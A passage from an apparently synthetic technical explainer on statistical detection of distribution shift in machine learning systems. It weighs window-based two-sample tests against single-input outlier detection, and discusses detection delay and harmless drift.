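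Two-sample tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected the shift more often in larger windows. One of them, the Cramér–von Mises test, had consistently high detection rates even with 16 images. Such rates are expected because, if scores are Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.773 corresponds to a rise of about 1.06 standard deviations, and a test on the mean of 16 independent scores would detect that rise 97% of the time at a false alarm rate of 1%.

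However, Almansour and Tonguz measured detection only on shifted windows. Without a false alarm rate for normal windows, a test that flagged every window would look perfect. They also left the time needed to fill a window out of their timings, although they point out that it adds to the delay.

### Delay, rare inputs and harmless drift

By the time an alarm comes, the system has already acted on every shifted input in the window. If neighboring frames have a correlation of 0.9, detecting the 0.28 rise takes about five minutes, during which a car at 50 km/h covers 4 km. A chemical plant could make faulty product for days before the alarm.

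Averaging is also a poor way to find rare OOD inputs. Suppose one frame in 100 contains an obstacle that raises the score by 5 standard deviations. A single-frame threshold with a false alarm rate of 1% catches over 99% of the frames with obstacles. The mean score rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting that takes more than 5,000 independent frames, over 50 of which contain obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest that outlier detection may be better when only a tenth of the inputs have changed. A monitor can run both tests if the user divides the tolerable false alarms between them.

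With enough inputs, a test will also detect differences that don't matter. A harmless seasonal change that raises the mean score by 0.05 standard deviations becomes detectable after the same 5,000 frames. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference even between the official training and test images of MNIST, partly because the 6s in the training set lean slightly further to the right. Neither this difference nor a detectable change in the angle of photographed objects harmed the classifier. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they propose having someone label the images that look most unlike the normal data and checking the classifier's answers on those.

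Testing more inputs doesn't help if the shift leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, as happens with the linear autoencoder when both thermometers in the tank read 50 degrees too high. A test of the autoencoder's reconstruction errors with a false alarm rate of 1% still raises an alarm 1% of the time, however many readings it averages. A two-sample test on the temperatures would detect the change within a few readings.
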